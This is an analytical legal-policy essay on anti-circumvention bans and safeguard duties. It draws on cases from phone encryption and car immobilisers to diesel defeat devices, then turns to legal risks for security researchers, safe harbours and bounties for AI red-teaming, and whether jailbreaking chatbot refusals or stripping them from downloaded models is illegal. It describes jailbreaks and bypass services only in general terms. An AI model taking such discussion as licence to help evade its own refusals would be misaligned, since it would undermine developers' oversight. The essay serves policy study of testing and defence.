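Phone companies had built their networks without encryption three years before the ban, so the ban did not cause that choice. It could still have discouraged them from adding encryption later. The ban let the industry treat eavesdropping as a problem for the police, as Wheeler did at the hearing, and let customers believe that their calls were private.

Phone companies had other reasons to wait. Encrypting an analogue call requires equipment at both ends, so encryption wouldn't have worked with the phones people already owned. The industry was also moving to digital phones. Jay Kitchen, who represented companies selling digital services, told the hearing that these phones would solve the problem because they were more secure, but a month later cryptographers announced that they had broken a cipher that American digital phones used to protect dialled numbers.

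Callers also put little pressure on the companies. People rarely find out that a stranger has overheard their call, and the FCC's general counsel told the hearing that the agency had received only a handful of complaints. A phone company that left calls unencrypted therefore lost few customers. This seems enough to explain the lack of encryption without appealing to the ban, although nobody can observe what the companies would have done if Congress had not passed it.

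The ban probably did the least to deter the most harmful listeners. Urgent Communications' *Much ado about wireless telephone privacy* argues that restrictions on scanners deter casual listeners, who rarely know the callers and soon get bored, but not people who listen in order to commit fraud or espionage. In the invented model, every circumventor does the same harm. But if the few people with the most to gain also do most of the harm, a modest penalty reduces the number of listeners much more than it reduces the damage.

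Switzerland's rule protected only encrypted services. That might seem a better way to encourage encryption, but callers were the ones who needed the law's protection, and they would have lost it if their phone company had left calls unencrypted.

### Cloned phones

The same phone companies acted much faster against a fraud that they paid for themselves. Analogue phones sent their identification numbers to the network without encryption. Criminals picked up these numbers and copied them into other phones, and calls from these "cloned" phones appeared on the original customer's bill. The companies usually cancelled the charges and, by industry estimates, lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the mid-1990s.

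They responded with several safeguards. Some required customers to enter a PIN before a call. Some installed equipment that recognized each phone's radio signal, or software that looked for unusual calling patterns. Newer phones could prove their identity with a secret key that they never transmitted.

The law banned both practices, so it can't be the reason the companies treated the two problems differently. Dusollier notes that a federal statute prohibits selling or using equipment modified to obtain phone service without authorization. The companies wanted more legislation as well as better technology. In September 1997, a House subcommittee held the hearing printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), and in April 1998 Congress made it easier to prosecute people who possessed cloning equipment. By then most of the new safeguards were in use.

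This comparison is informative because it involves the same companies, phones and years. The main difference was that a cloned phone cost the company money and an overheard call didn't. The expense of the safeguards is the other plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. A company could detect many cloned phones with equipment in its own network, while encryption would have required replacing its customers' phones. However, the companies also introduced the secret-key system, which required new phones too.

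### The European immobiliser mandate

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. Without a legal requirement, carmakers choose whether to install one, but the driver or an insurer bears the loss if someone steals the car. In November 1995, the European Union adopted a rule requiring all new passenger cars to have immobilisers that met detailed specifications from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch data to measure the effect of this requirement in *The Engine Immobilizer*.

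Immobilisers had been on the market since about 1990, mostly in expensive cars. The share of new Dutch cars that had one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, as many manufacturers complied with the mandate before its deadline. Car theft was a crime in both the Netherlands and the United States throughout this period, but the United States had no such mandate, and adoption there was slower. By 2010, about a third of American cars on the road had an immobiliser, compared with almost 90% of Dutch cars.

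Cars with immobilisers are newer than cars without them, and thieves prefer some ages and models to others, so simply comparing the two groups' theft rates would be misleading. Van Ours and Vollaard instead followed 24 models that were on sale both before and after the immobiliser became standard. Manufacturers made that change in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could separate the device's effect from the effects of a car's model, age, year of manufacture and year of theft. Their data cover Dutch thefts from 1995 to 2008.

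Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that thieves were 72% less likely to steal cars with the device than older cars without it. Part of this gap arose because thieves had turned to the older cars, whose risk of theft rose by 26%. The researchers subtracted that increase to get a net reduction of 46%.

These percentages are too large because they are changes in the logarithm of theft, reported as if they were percentage changes. When converted exactly, the results imply that thieves stole protected cars 51% less often than unprotected ones, and that the net reduction was 37%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. The estimate of displacement to older cars is also uncertain, because it is only about twice its standard error.

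The mandate cost less than the thefts it prevented would have. An immobiliser cost no more than €50, and by the published version's estimate, manufacturers had to fit 34 of them to prevent one theft, so preventing a theft cost at most €1,700. The working paper cites estimates that a car theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000.

The working paper's estimated reduction was about twice as large for small, cheaper cars as for mid-size and executive ones, and the estimate for executive cars was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Police investigators similarly said that the device stopped joyriders and people who wanted a lift home after a night out, but was less of an obstacle to professionals.

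Few Dutch drivers added security devices to their cars before the mandate, even though the immobiliser seemed to be a bargain. Van Ours and Vollaard concluded that drivers don't prepare well for rare events, as only about one Dutch car in 200 was stolen each year before the mandate. They found little sign that immobilisers also protected other people, as the hidden Lojack device did, which could have been another reason for drivers not to buy one. Thieves could often tell from a car's model or number plate whether it was likely to have an immobiliser, so they moved on to older cars.

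The immobiliser case therefore involves both harm to others and customers who don't ask for enough protection. In either situation, a carmaker has little reason to install a safeguard, because it doesn't bear the loss and buyers won't pay extra to avoid it.

Van Ours and Vollaard also studied a Dutch rule that has required burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes since 1999. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* estimates that the rule reduced the yearly burglary rate in those homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglary was already illegal, so here too a duty to install security reduced a crime that a ban had not eliminated. Farrell and Brown (2016) link car security to falling theft more broadly, arguing that the spread of better devices matches the timing of the fall in several countries.

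### Kia and Hyundai

Canada required immobilisers in new cars from 2007, but the United States never did. By the 2015 model year, according to an insurers' research institute, immobilisers were standard in only 26% of Kia and Hyundai's American models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Both companies installed them in the cars they sold in Canada.

Many thieves exploited this after videos about stealing the cars spread on social media in 2021 and 2022. The rate of theft claims for Kia and Hyundai cars in the United States rose roughly tenfold between early 2020 and early 2023. By February 2023, federal regulators had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

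The comparison with Canada is good evidence that a duty makes safeguards more robust, because the same companies sold similar cars in both countries and theft was illegal in both. It also shows that carmakers can adopt a safeguard widely without a duty, as most of these companies' competitors had, and that the duty mattered most for the companies that would otherwise have done the least.

Kia and Hyundai began offering a free software update for about 8.3 million cars in February 2023. That May they agreed to a settlement worth about $200 million with the owners of about 9 million cars. In December 2025 they settled with the attorneys general of 35 states, promising to install immobilisers in all future cars for the American market and to offer owners a free part to reinforce the ignition. Minnesota's attorney general said the repairs could cost more than $500 million.

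The settlement with owners comes to about $22 a car, which is probably less than an immobiliser would have cost. A company that expected to pay only that much would have had no financial reason to install one. The repairs could bring the total to about $78 a car, excluding the software update, other lawsuits and lost sales. But the companies could have expected to pay nothing if they thought nobody would notice the missing device.

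Their liability also depends on whether courts hold only the thief responsible. In American negligence law, a later act by someone else can be an "intervening cause" that relieves the first party of responsibility. Courts have often used this reasoning to protect drivers who left their keys in an unlocked car that a thief then crashed.

Kia and Hyundai made a similar argument when cities sued them over the cost of the thefts. In November 2023 James Selna, a federal judge in California, let the cities' main claims proceed, because the companies could have foreseen that cars without immobilisers would attract thieves. The ruling came early in the case, so the cities still had to prove their claims.

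If courts accept the intervening-cause argument and blame only the person who circumvents a safeguard, its owner bears less of the loss and has less reason to strengthen it. But outlawing circumvention doesn't require courts to accept that argument. Theft is a crime, and Selna still held that a jury could blame the carmakers for making it easy.

### Diesel trucks without pollution controls

A modern diesel pickup has filters, catalysts and software that limit its pollution. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, says these trucks emit about a fiftieth as much nitrogen oxides per mile as pickups did in the 1980s. Some owners remove the controls to save on maintenance and fuel or to get more power. The manufacturer has already sold the truck and loses nothing, while the extra pollution harms people nearby.

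The Clean Air Act bans both the act of circumvention and the tools for it. No one may knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls. The Act also prohibits making, selling or installing a "defeat device", a part whose principal effect is to bypass those controls, by anyone who knows or should know that customers will use it that way. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each defeat device. For each act of tampering, it was $4,819 for an individual and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer.

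The EPA estimated that people had nonetheless removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups between 2009 and 2020, about 15% of those originally sold with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx, the same amount that 9 million additional pickups with working controls would emit.

The estimate comes from the sales records of 26 companies that the EPA had investigated. The agency assumed that each product sold for removing a truck's controls was used on one truck, because the sellers usually locked each copy to a single vehicle. That could overstate the number if some buyers never used the product. The EPA also left out other sellers, other kinds of vehicle and milder forms of tampering, so the true total may be much higher. The agency says its figures are not a national estimate.

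The tool ban evidently didn't keep defeat devices off the market. The EPA had settled more than 70 civil cases involving over a million of them in the preceding few years, but many sellers operated online and some kept their business out of their records. The agency focused on manufacturers and suppliers and hoped the states would do more about individual trucks.

### What engine makers have to prevent

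Federal rules also require engine makers to account for owners who might change settings that affect pollution. FindLaw reproduces a rule for off-road engines that lets the EPA test an engine at any setting an owner could physically reach. The manufacturer must either keep the engine clean at every such setting or put the dirtier settings out of reach. A setting doesn't count as adjustable if the manufacturer has permanently sealed it or people can't normally reach it with ordinary tools.

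The version for road vehicles, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has more detailed tests. To judge whether owners are likely to get past a limit, the EPA can consider:

- how difficult and expensive it would be to remove or exceed;
- whether an attempt would damage the vehicle, so that parts need replacing;
- how the change would affect the vehicle's performance;
- what owners have done with similar vehicles already on the road.

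Electronic parts get specific treatment. The rule mentions covering a circuit board in epoxy resin so that nobody can reach its components.

These tests avoid much of the difficulty courts have in judging a safeguard. Agency engineers consider its strength before the vehicle goes on sale, so a later break-in doesn't influence them. Manufacturers must also meet a general requirement, reproduced by J. J. Keller, to use "good engineering judgment" and to explain that judgment in writing within 15 working days if the EPA asks.

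The rules were poorly suited to preventing the tampering in the 2020 report. The EPA found that the most common defeat devices were software files and the equipment for loading them, and epoxy on a circuit board doesn't stop someone from replacing the software. The agency updated its rules on adjustable settings in 2023, partly to deal with electronic controls, but the trucks in the report all predate that change.

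The 15% figure shows that a serious problem remained despite a duty and a ban, but it doesn't show that the duty failed, because nobody knows how many people would have removed the controls without it. Emissions have fallen a great deal overall. According to The Trucker's *Fuel retailers urge EPA to safeguard emissions reductions achievements*, trade associations for truck stops and other fuel sellers credit diesel exhaust fluid with a 76% fall in NOx from heavy vehicles since 2010. The associations represent sellers of the fluid, and the fall depends on emission standards as well as on tamper resistance.

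### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has recently weakened the ban and proposed to weaken one of the safeguards. In 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had spent seven months in prison for removing emission controls. The opinion column *Proposed EPA changes could save truckers billions* (Gabel, 2026) describes how the EPA's head helped secure the pardon.

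On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system, which monitors its emission controls. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the deputy attorney general also told prosecutors in a memo to drop pending cases. The department said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization". E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* notes that the government can still seek civil penalties.

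The change also helped a company that had already been convicted. The law firm Sidley (2026) reports that in March a court ended the probation of its client Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled the rest of the company's criminal fines. The government didn't oppose the request.

The proposed change to the safeguard concerns diesel exhaust fluid, which many engines need to remove NOx. If the fluid runs out or the system detects a fault, the engine reduces its own power, sometimes until the truck can barely move. This reduction, which engineers call a derate, makes the emission controls more robust because a truck is nearly useless without them.

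In July 2026 the EPA proposed to replace derates with warnings. Gabel describes false fault readings that slowed trucks to 10 miles an hour, leaving drivers stuck on rural roads or with livestock on board. Gabel also quotes the agency's estimate that the change would save truckers $12 billion. Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, reports that the proposal also drops a planned extension of the warranty on emission equipment. A longer warranty would have made manufacturers pay for more repairs, giving truck owners one less reason to remove the equipment.

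Eight environmental groups oppose the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), arguing that it would encourage tampering and leave nothing to ensure that trucks have the fluid they need. They calculate that total NOx from heavy road vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would be up to 38% higher if 2% of those vehicles ran without the fluid, and up to 372% higher if 20% did. These calculations don't predict how many drivers would stop using the fluid.

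The fuel sellers take a position between the two. They asked the EPA to keep derates as an "enforcement backstop", with clear warnings, and to give its earlier guidance on the problem time to work. The proposal described in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) was still awaiting a final decision in mid-November.

The dispute shows how a strong safeguard can increase the demand for circumvention. When a false alarm stops a truck, the driver loses a day's work and so has more to gain from removing the system. In the invented model, the gain from circumvention doesn't depend on the safeguard. If that gain instead grows as the safeguard gets stronger, a duty to build a stronger but unreliable safeguard could increase tampering. Record companies faced the same problem with music discs that failed in ordinary players.

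### How far a ban and a duty go

None of these cases shows that a ban made a company weaken a safeguard it already had. Phone companies left calls unencrypted before Congress banned listening, and carmakers left out immobilisers even though theft had always been a crime. The model predicts little weakening by owners who bear little of the loss, because their safeguards are hardly robust to begin with. The cases are much better evidence that a ban doesn't make such owners build robust safeguards.

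The evidence that a legal duty leads to stronger safeguards is strongest for immobilisers. Dutch adoption rose to 100% within a few years, just as the mandate came into force, and Kia and Hyundai installed immobilisers where the law required them. Rising theft in the early 1990s also gave manufacturers a reason to install them, but slower adoption in the United States suggests that adoption would have taken much longer without a mandate.

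Diesel engines show that more robustness doesn't always prevent much of the harm. Drivers want to keep an immobiliser because it protects the car and requires no effort. A truck owner who wants to remove the emission controls has the vehicle, the tools and as much time as needed, and the manufacturer can't see what happens after the sale. A duty on manufacturers can make removal harder, but someone still has to deter the owners and sellers who try. A ban on circumvention is therefore more useful for trucks than for cars with immobilisers, and this difference also matters for any robustness duty on AI developers.

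A duty can also become outdated. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves reportedly found immobilisers that met the European standard almost impossible to defeat at first, and the devices remained about equally effective for ten years. Thieves then learned to start cars by reprogramming the electronics. Under a uniform standard, every thief works on the same obstacle, and a manufacturer that has met the standard has no legal reason to do better until the government changes it.

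## Does banning circumvention stop the testing that makes safeguards stronger?

Owners learn how strong a safeguard is largely from people who try to break it. If a ban on circumvention deters them, safeguards can end up weaker even though owners spend as much on them as before.

A National Research Council committee described how specialists in encryption and computer security do this testing. One group proposes a safeguard and others attack it, ideally before anyone relies on it. Some attacks need only pencil and paper, such as showing that the designer made a false mathematical assumption. A design that survives such criticism can still fail in use, because a programmer made a mistake in building it or the designer misjudged how much money and cleverness attackers would put into breaking it. Finding those faults requires trying to break the finished product.

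A ban on circumvention still allows some of this testing. Careful companies employ "tiger teams" to attack their own products, and a few large customers insist on testing a product before they buy it. These testers have the owner's permission, but outsiders who test a product on their own initiative usually don't. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) state in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that such outsiders find the vast majority of critical software flaws, though they give no figure.

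Java, a programming system from Sun Microsystems, is an example of how outside testing can lead to stronger safeguards. Sun claimed that web browsers could safely run Java programs sent by strangers. In 1996 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his students tested that claim as a research project and got past Java's security. Sun and the browser company Netscape released quick fixes soon after the attacks became public. One of the students then analysed the underlying problem, and Sun adopted his suggestions in its next version.

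The committee members thought that press coverage forces companies to deal with flaws, because companies can no longer hope that customers won't find out. Publicity matters most when the owner bears little of the loss. In the invented model, an owner that bears 10% of the loss builds no robustness, while one that bears 30% builds a robustness of 0.41. If the first owner loses enough customers to bad publicity to raise its share to 30%, it starts to invest.

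### Why testers are easier to deter than attackers

Testers who publish a flaw usually sign their work and often have an employer that lawyers can write to, while attackers hide their identities. The expected penalty may therefore be much larger for testers than for the attackers the law is meant to stop.

In the model, the owner who bears the whole loss spends 32 on robustness of 1.61. Suppose that spending stays fixed, but the safeguard has a hidden flaw that halves its robustness unless a tester finds it and the owner repairs it at no cost. Testers find the flaw 60% of the time if they can work freely, but only 30% of the time if a ban deters them.

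| Expected penalty for attackers | Share who circumvent if testers work freely | Share who circumvent if the ban deters testers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 23% |

With an expected penalty of 0.5, a ban that deters testers still reduces the share of people who circumvent the safeguard from 30% to 23%, but a ban that did not deter them would reduce it to 18%. With a penalty of 0.1, the ban that deters testers raises the share to 34%, and with a penalty of about 0.22, it does not change the share. These figures depend on how many testers a ban deters and how often they would have found the flaw, and nobody has measured either for a real safeguard.

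### The music industry's challenge

Felten was also at the centre of the first well-known dispute over testing under the DMCA. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group trying to create a protected music format, invited the public to attack several technologies it was considering. Most were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording. Felten and researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox defeated the watermarks.

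According to Walsh's *Anti-Circumvention Law* (2020), when the team tried to present its results at an academic conference, SDMI representatives threatened the researchers with liability under the DMCA in a letter also sent to their employers and the conference organisers. The researchers withdrew the paper and went to court. SDMI then withdrew its threat, and part of the research appeared at a later conference. At least one member of the team decided to do no more research in the field.

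SDMI had asked for the attacks, so it knew that its watermarks had failed. The threat held back publication, which would have let other designers learn from the attacks and shown record companies and electronics makers what they were being asked to adopt. The case can't show whether the threat left consumers with a weaker product, because SDMI never produced a system that people used.

In Walsh's second example, Princeton researchers discovered security flaws in the copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music discs, but spent several weeks consulting lawyers about the DMCA before publishing. The delay put other people at risk. Another researcher, apparently unaware of the legal risk, announced the problem first. Walsh cites an estimate that the software had compromised more than 500,000 networks, including government and military ones.

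The law delayed this warning but didn't suppress it, and the delay ended only because someone else found the same flaws. Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, chose examples that support the group's aim of getting courts to strike down section 1201. We also can't tell from two disputes how often researchers quietly drop a project.

### Exceptions that depend on permission

Section 1201 already had exceptions for encryption research and security testing when SDMI sent its letter. The National Research Council's committee members had criticised both exceptions a year earlier, although they considered the act a fairly good compromise for a law that bans circumvention in general.

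The law doesn't specify whose permission an encryption researcher must try to get, or how long the researcher must wait for an answer. The committee members imagined a library that buys software to control access to a valuable collection. A researcher might have to ask the library, the software company or both, and it is unclear what happens if one agrees and the other refuses.

Courts must also consider whether the researcher studies encryption, works in the field or has training in it. That counts against amateurs, who can be among the best at finding flaws and sometimes find them by accident. The separate exception for security testing covers only "accessing a computer, computer system, or computer network". The committee members thought the Java research was a prime example of security testing that this wording leaves out.

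Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* notes that the Librarian of Congress granted a broader temporary exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. Researchers don't need the manufacturer's permission to use it. Like every temporary exemption, though, it doesn't protect a researcher who distributes the program used in a test. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing under another law or for breach of contract.

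### Asking 75 companies for permission

During the debate over the 2015 exemption, a software industry group argued that researchers had offered little evidence that section 1201 stopped them from testing. It added that almost all software companies already had careful procedures for working with outsiders. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues set out to check both claims.

Four researchers with established reputations were recruited for the study: a senior academic, a junior academic, and two independent researchers, one in the United States and one in the European Union. Three others agreed to take part but then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with or that funded their work.

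Each of the four researchers asked different companies for permission to test a particular consumer product, such as a printer, a tablet or a smart home device. The 75 companies ranged from start-ups to some of the largest firms in the United States. The researchers emailed a manager at each company, usually one in a technical job. If nobody replied, three of the researchers sent a letter to the company's lawyers. About half the emails explicitly asked for permission to circumvent security mechanisms under the DMCA.

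| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| No reply | 39 |
| Permission granted | 15 |
| Discussion faded without an answer | 10 |
| Researchers ended the exchange, mostly because the company wanted a phone call | 6 |
| Permission refused | 5 |

Only 15 of the companies, a fifth of the total, said yes, and only two of them set no conditions. About four-fifths of the 15 wanted to hear about any flaws before the researchers published them. Four asked for editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One approval took eight months. One company refused a "blanket request to waive the rights" it had under the DMCA.

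Thirteen of the 38 companies that academics approached gave permission, compared with two of the 37 that independent researchers approached. Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference.

At least for consumer products, these results undermine the claim that almost all companies had procedures. They are weaker evidence that companies want to stop testing, because a manager may ignore a stranger's email for many reasons, and the researchers' refusal to speak by phone ended several promising conversations. The American independent researcher also sent no letters, although letters brought only four replies in the whole study.

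The committee members were right to ask how long an encryption researcher must wait for an answer, since 39 companies did not give one. A manufacturer's silence matters less under the exception for security testing, which requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, not its manufacturer. Someone who buys a printer may therefore be able to test it without asking its manufacturer, but testing a service on a company's own servers requires that company's consent.

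Where a tester does need the company's permission, a company that bears the loss from a weak safeguard has a reason to give it, but that company would invest in the safeguard anyway. A company whose customers bear the loss has a reason to refuse, because it gains little from a test and risks embarrassment. The rule therefore lets companies block testing when publicity might be the only pressure on them to build stronger safeguards.

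### What researchers do about the risk

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken part in public mailing lists about security flaws. They invited 1,369 people and got usable answers from 110.

About half of the 110 respondents had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter had dropped or changed a project because of it. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with that statement as with statements about other obstacles, such as a lack of time or data. Companies had threatened 22% of them with legal action, but only two people had ever been defendants in court.

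One respondent said they had "sat on a vuln [security flaw] for a decade". Others said they destroyed their notes or published anonymously. A few said they were threatened and published anyway.

Only 8% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who had received threats may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages probably overstate the problem. The survey also covered legal action in general, so it doesn't separate the effect of anti-circumvention law from that of contract, defamation or computer-misuse law.

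A more recent study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), helps with that last point. It gathered the experiences of 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in Britain or the United States, and of eight lawyers and other professionals who support such researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that participants mentioned contract law by far the most often, because a product's terms of service may forbid independent study. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came second and the DMCA third.

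Participants had abandoned projects, avoided whole areas of research and kept findings to themselves. Some had built up a private stock of flaws that they were afraid to report. One reported turning down a stranger's offer to buy their stock and their silence for enough money to move their whole family to a better neighbourhood. When a less scrupulous researcher accepts such an offer, an attacker learns of flaws that the owner still doesn't know about.

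Park and Thomas chose people who had run into legal risks, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. It does suggest that exempting testers from section 1201 would remove only part of what deters them. Several participants said the DMCA's exemption for security research wasn't always enough to reassure them.

Cases outside copyright law support this. *Research Threats*, a list of legal action against security researchers, includes a lawsuit that an American city brought against a researcher after a ransomware gang attacked the city's systems. The city's four claims included invasion of privacy and negligence, and none relied on a ban on circumvention. The list also includes the case of the German programmer whom prosecutors charged over Modern Solution's database password, under a law that does punish getting past a safeguard.

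Neither group of researchers measured whether products became weaker. Their evidence is about the claim that legal risk discourages testing. The further claim, that less testing leaves safeguards weaker, rests on cases such as Java and on how the field works.

### Safe harbours for AI testers

Testers of AI systems depend on the developer more than other security researchers do. Anyone can buy a printer and take it apart, but testing a model on the developer's servers requires an account, which the developer can close.

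*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) It also reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. For a researcher who uses the same account for other work, a suspension can be a heavier penalty than a small fine, and the company can impose it without going to court.

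Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions with their peers, that some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some studied milder problems than they would otherwise have chosen, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had the impression that knowing someone at a company made it easier to get into its official access programme. These observations come from people who wanted the rules to change, and the paper doesn't count how many projects suffered.

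Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers from losing their accounts. A company could let trusted universities or non-profits choose which researchers get protected accounts, or it could leave access open to everyone and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

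Both commitments matter for a model that runs on the developer's servers. The technical one is mostly unnecessary for a downloadable model, since nobody can suspend a copy on the tester's own computer.

Security researchers have a specific exemption from section 1201, but AI researchers have less protection because the Librarian of Congress refused a similar exemption for their work in 2024. This was partly because of a lack of evidence that the section was deterring that work.

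Developers also pay for tests through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI selected its participants and required them to keep their findings confidential.

Unlike a safe harbour, a bounty gives skilled people a reason to spend weeks on a difficult safeguard. But the developer decides which safeguards to include, who may take part and what to make public. A bounty therefore works best for flaws that the developer already wants to fix. It puts little pressure on a developer that would prefer not to know about flaws, whereas independent testers with a safe harbour can choose their own targets and publish their findings.

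### Promises and statutes

A developer's promise doesn't stop prosecutors, or other companies whose data or software the test affects, from taking legal action. Governments can provide some of the missing protection.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it is easier to withdraw than a statute. It also wasn't written for AI. Testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers, for example, may not concern a "security flaw", so Longpre and colleagues want protection for research on any behaviour that a company's usage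 policy forbids.

Some European countries have gone further. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as having laws that protect security research within specific limits. In the preamble to its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, the EU urges member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability as far as possible, but the preamble isn't binding.

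### Protecting testers without protecting attackers

One argument for restricting testers is that criminals can also use the flaws they publish. The National Research Council's committee acknowledged that press coverage may encourage criminals to exploit a new flaw. Journalists also sometimes report that a product is completely broken when the flaw is hard to exploit. Security researchers disagreed about whether the benefits of such coverage outweighed the harm.

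The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company about a flaw first and publishes later. The committee members noted that academic journals and conferences already create such a delay, because six months to two years pass between submission and publication. In the permission study, one company asked for at least 60 days' notice, which would give it time to fix a flaw but still set a deadline. Another wanted sole discretion over what the researchers could publish, which would remove the deadline and most of the pressure to fix the flaw.

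Delaying publication works less well for some AI safeguards. A short delay is enough when the developer can fix a filter on its own servers, but changing what a model has been trained to refuse takes longer, and a jailbreak for a downloadable model keeps working for as long as anyone runs that version. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the kind of failure they found and how often it occurred, while giving the exact input that caused it only to the developer.

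Good faith is also hard to verify, because an intruder who is caught can claim to have been doing research. A law can avoid much of this difficulty by judging what people did instead of what they intended. Portugal's December 2025 law requires researchers to do no more than the test needs, seek no profit beyond their normal pay and report flaws immediately, which a thief could not do without alerting the victim.

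Another approach is to license testers in advance, as many places license locksmiths. According to the committee members, security specialists strongly opposed this because they thought that no existing body could judge who was competent and responsible, and that licensing would exclude the amateurs who find many of the flaws. The proposal to let universities choose which AI researchers get protected accounts also risks excluding people. In the study of 75 companies, independent researchers were already the least likely to get permission, and universities might overlook them too. Letting suspended researchers appeal keeps access open to independents, but the developer then has to decide in each case whether an account that looked like an attacker's belonged to a researcher.

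The hardest tests to protect are those that may produce illegal material. Testing whether an image model will generate sexual images of children could itself be a crime, whatever the tester's motive and even if the developer has promised not to sue. Letting anyone run such tests would give offenders an excuse. In November 2025 the British government proposed authorising only particular bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to run the tests.

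## Is it illegal today to get around an AI system's refusals?

In the United States, a user with a valid account who gets a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse probably isn't committing circumvention under copyright law or computer misuse. The user is usually breaking the developer's terms of service, though, and what they do with the answer may itself be a crime. Using a stolen key to access the chatbot is already a crime.

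| Conduct | Section 1201 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a hosted model with words | Probably lawful | Probably lawful from the user's own account | Usually a breach |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Probably lawful | Possibly a violation | Usually a breach |
| Using a stolen key or password | Disputed, but most trial courts find no violation | Violation | The thief may have no contract to break |
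| Selling a bypass service | Violation only if it bypasses an access control | Violation if it runs on stolen credentials | Breach if the seller is a customer |
| Removing refusals from a downloaded model | Probably lawful | Lawful on one's own computer | Depends on the licence |
| Harvesting answers to train a rival model | Probably lawful with valid accounts | Possibly a violation, especially after a ban | Usually a breach |

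The table says "probably" where the answer rests on an official opinion or on reasoning from older cases.

### The Copyright Office and jailbreaks

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) addresses this question in detail for copyright law. Researchers had asked for an exemption from the act ban so that they could test whether AI systems are trustworthy, including by looking for bias, false answers and security flaws. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing, largely because the research didn't seem to violate section 1201. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official at the office says the refusal was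 not a statement about whether such research is good policy.

Section 1201 defines a measure as effective if it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment to get access to a work. The Register checked three kinds of AI safeguard against that definition.

A login counts as an access control under section 1201 because the user has to supply a password or key, so breaking into a login system could violate that section. But the researchers used valid accounts in ways that broke the terms of service, sometimes opening new ones after a suspension. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question hold that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention, and the Register of Copyrights agreed.

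A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't require users to supply anything.

Refusals don't meet it either. The Register considered trained refusals along with filters and system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to a user's messages. None of them requires a user to apply anything to reach the system or its output, and she noted that a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. Even if refusals did control access, a jailbreak prompt might not circumvent them, because on the evidence she had, the system processes it like any other prompt and nothing is removed or switched off. Any penalty comes from the developer enforcing its terms of service.

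A chatbot responds to anyone who signs in but refuses some requests because of their content. Unlike an encrypted film disc, it usually has no key that unlocks the answers it refuses to give.

Under this reasoning, a developer gains no protection from section 1201 by making its refusals harder to get past. Kaplan protected CSS, however weak it was, because it took the form of an access control, which refusals do not. If the developer instead put a dangerous capability behind a login for approved customers, it would have an access control, even if the login was weak. The section therefore gives developers some reason to prefer account controls to refusals, but only a modest one, because most courts wouldn't apply the section to someone who borrowed an approved customer's password.

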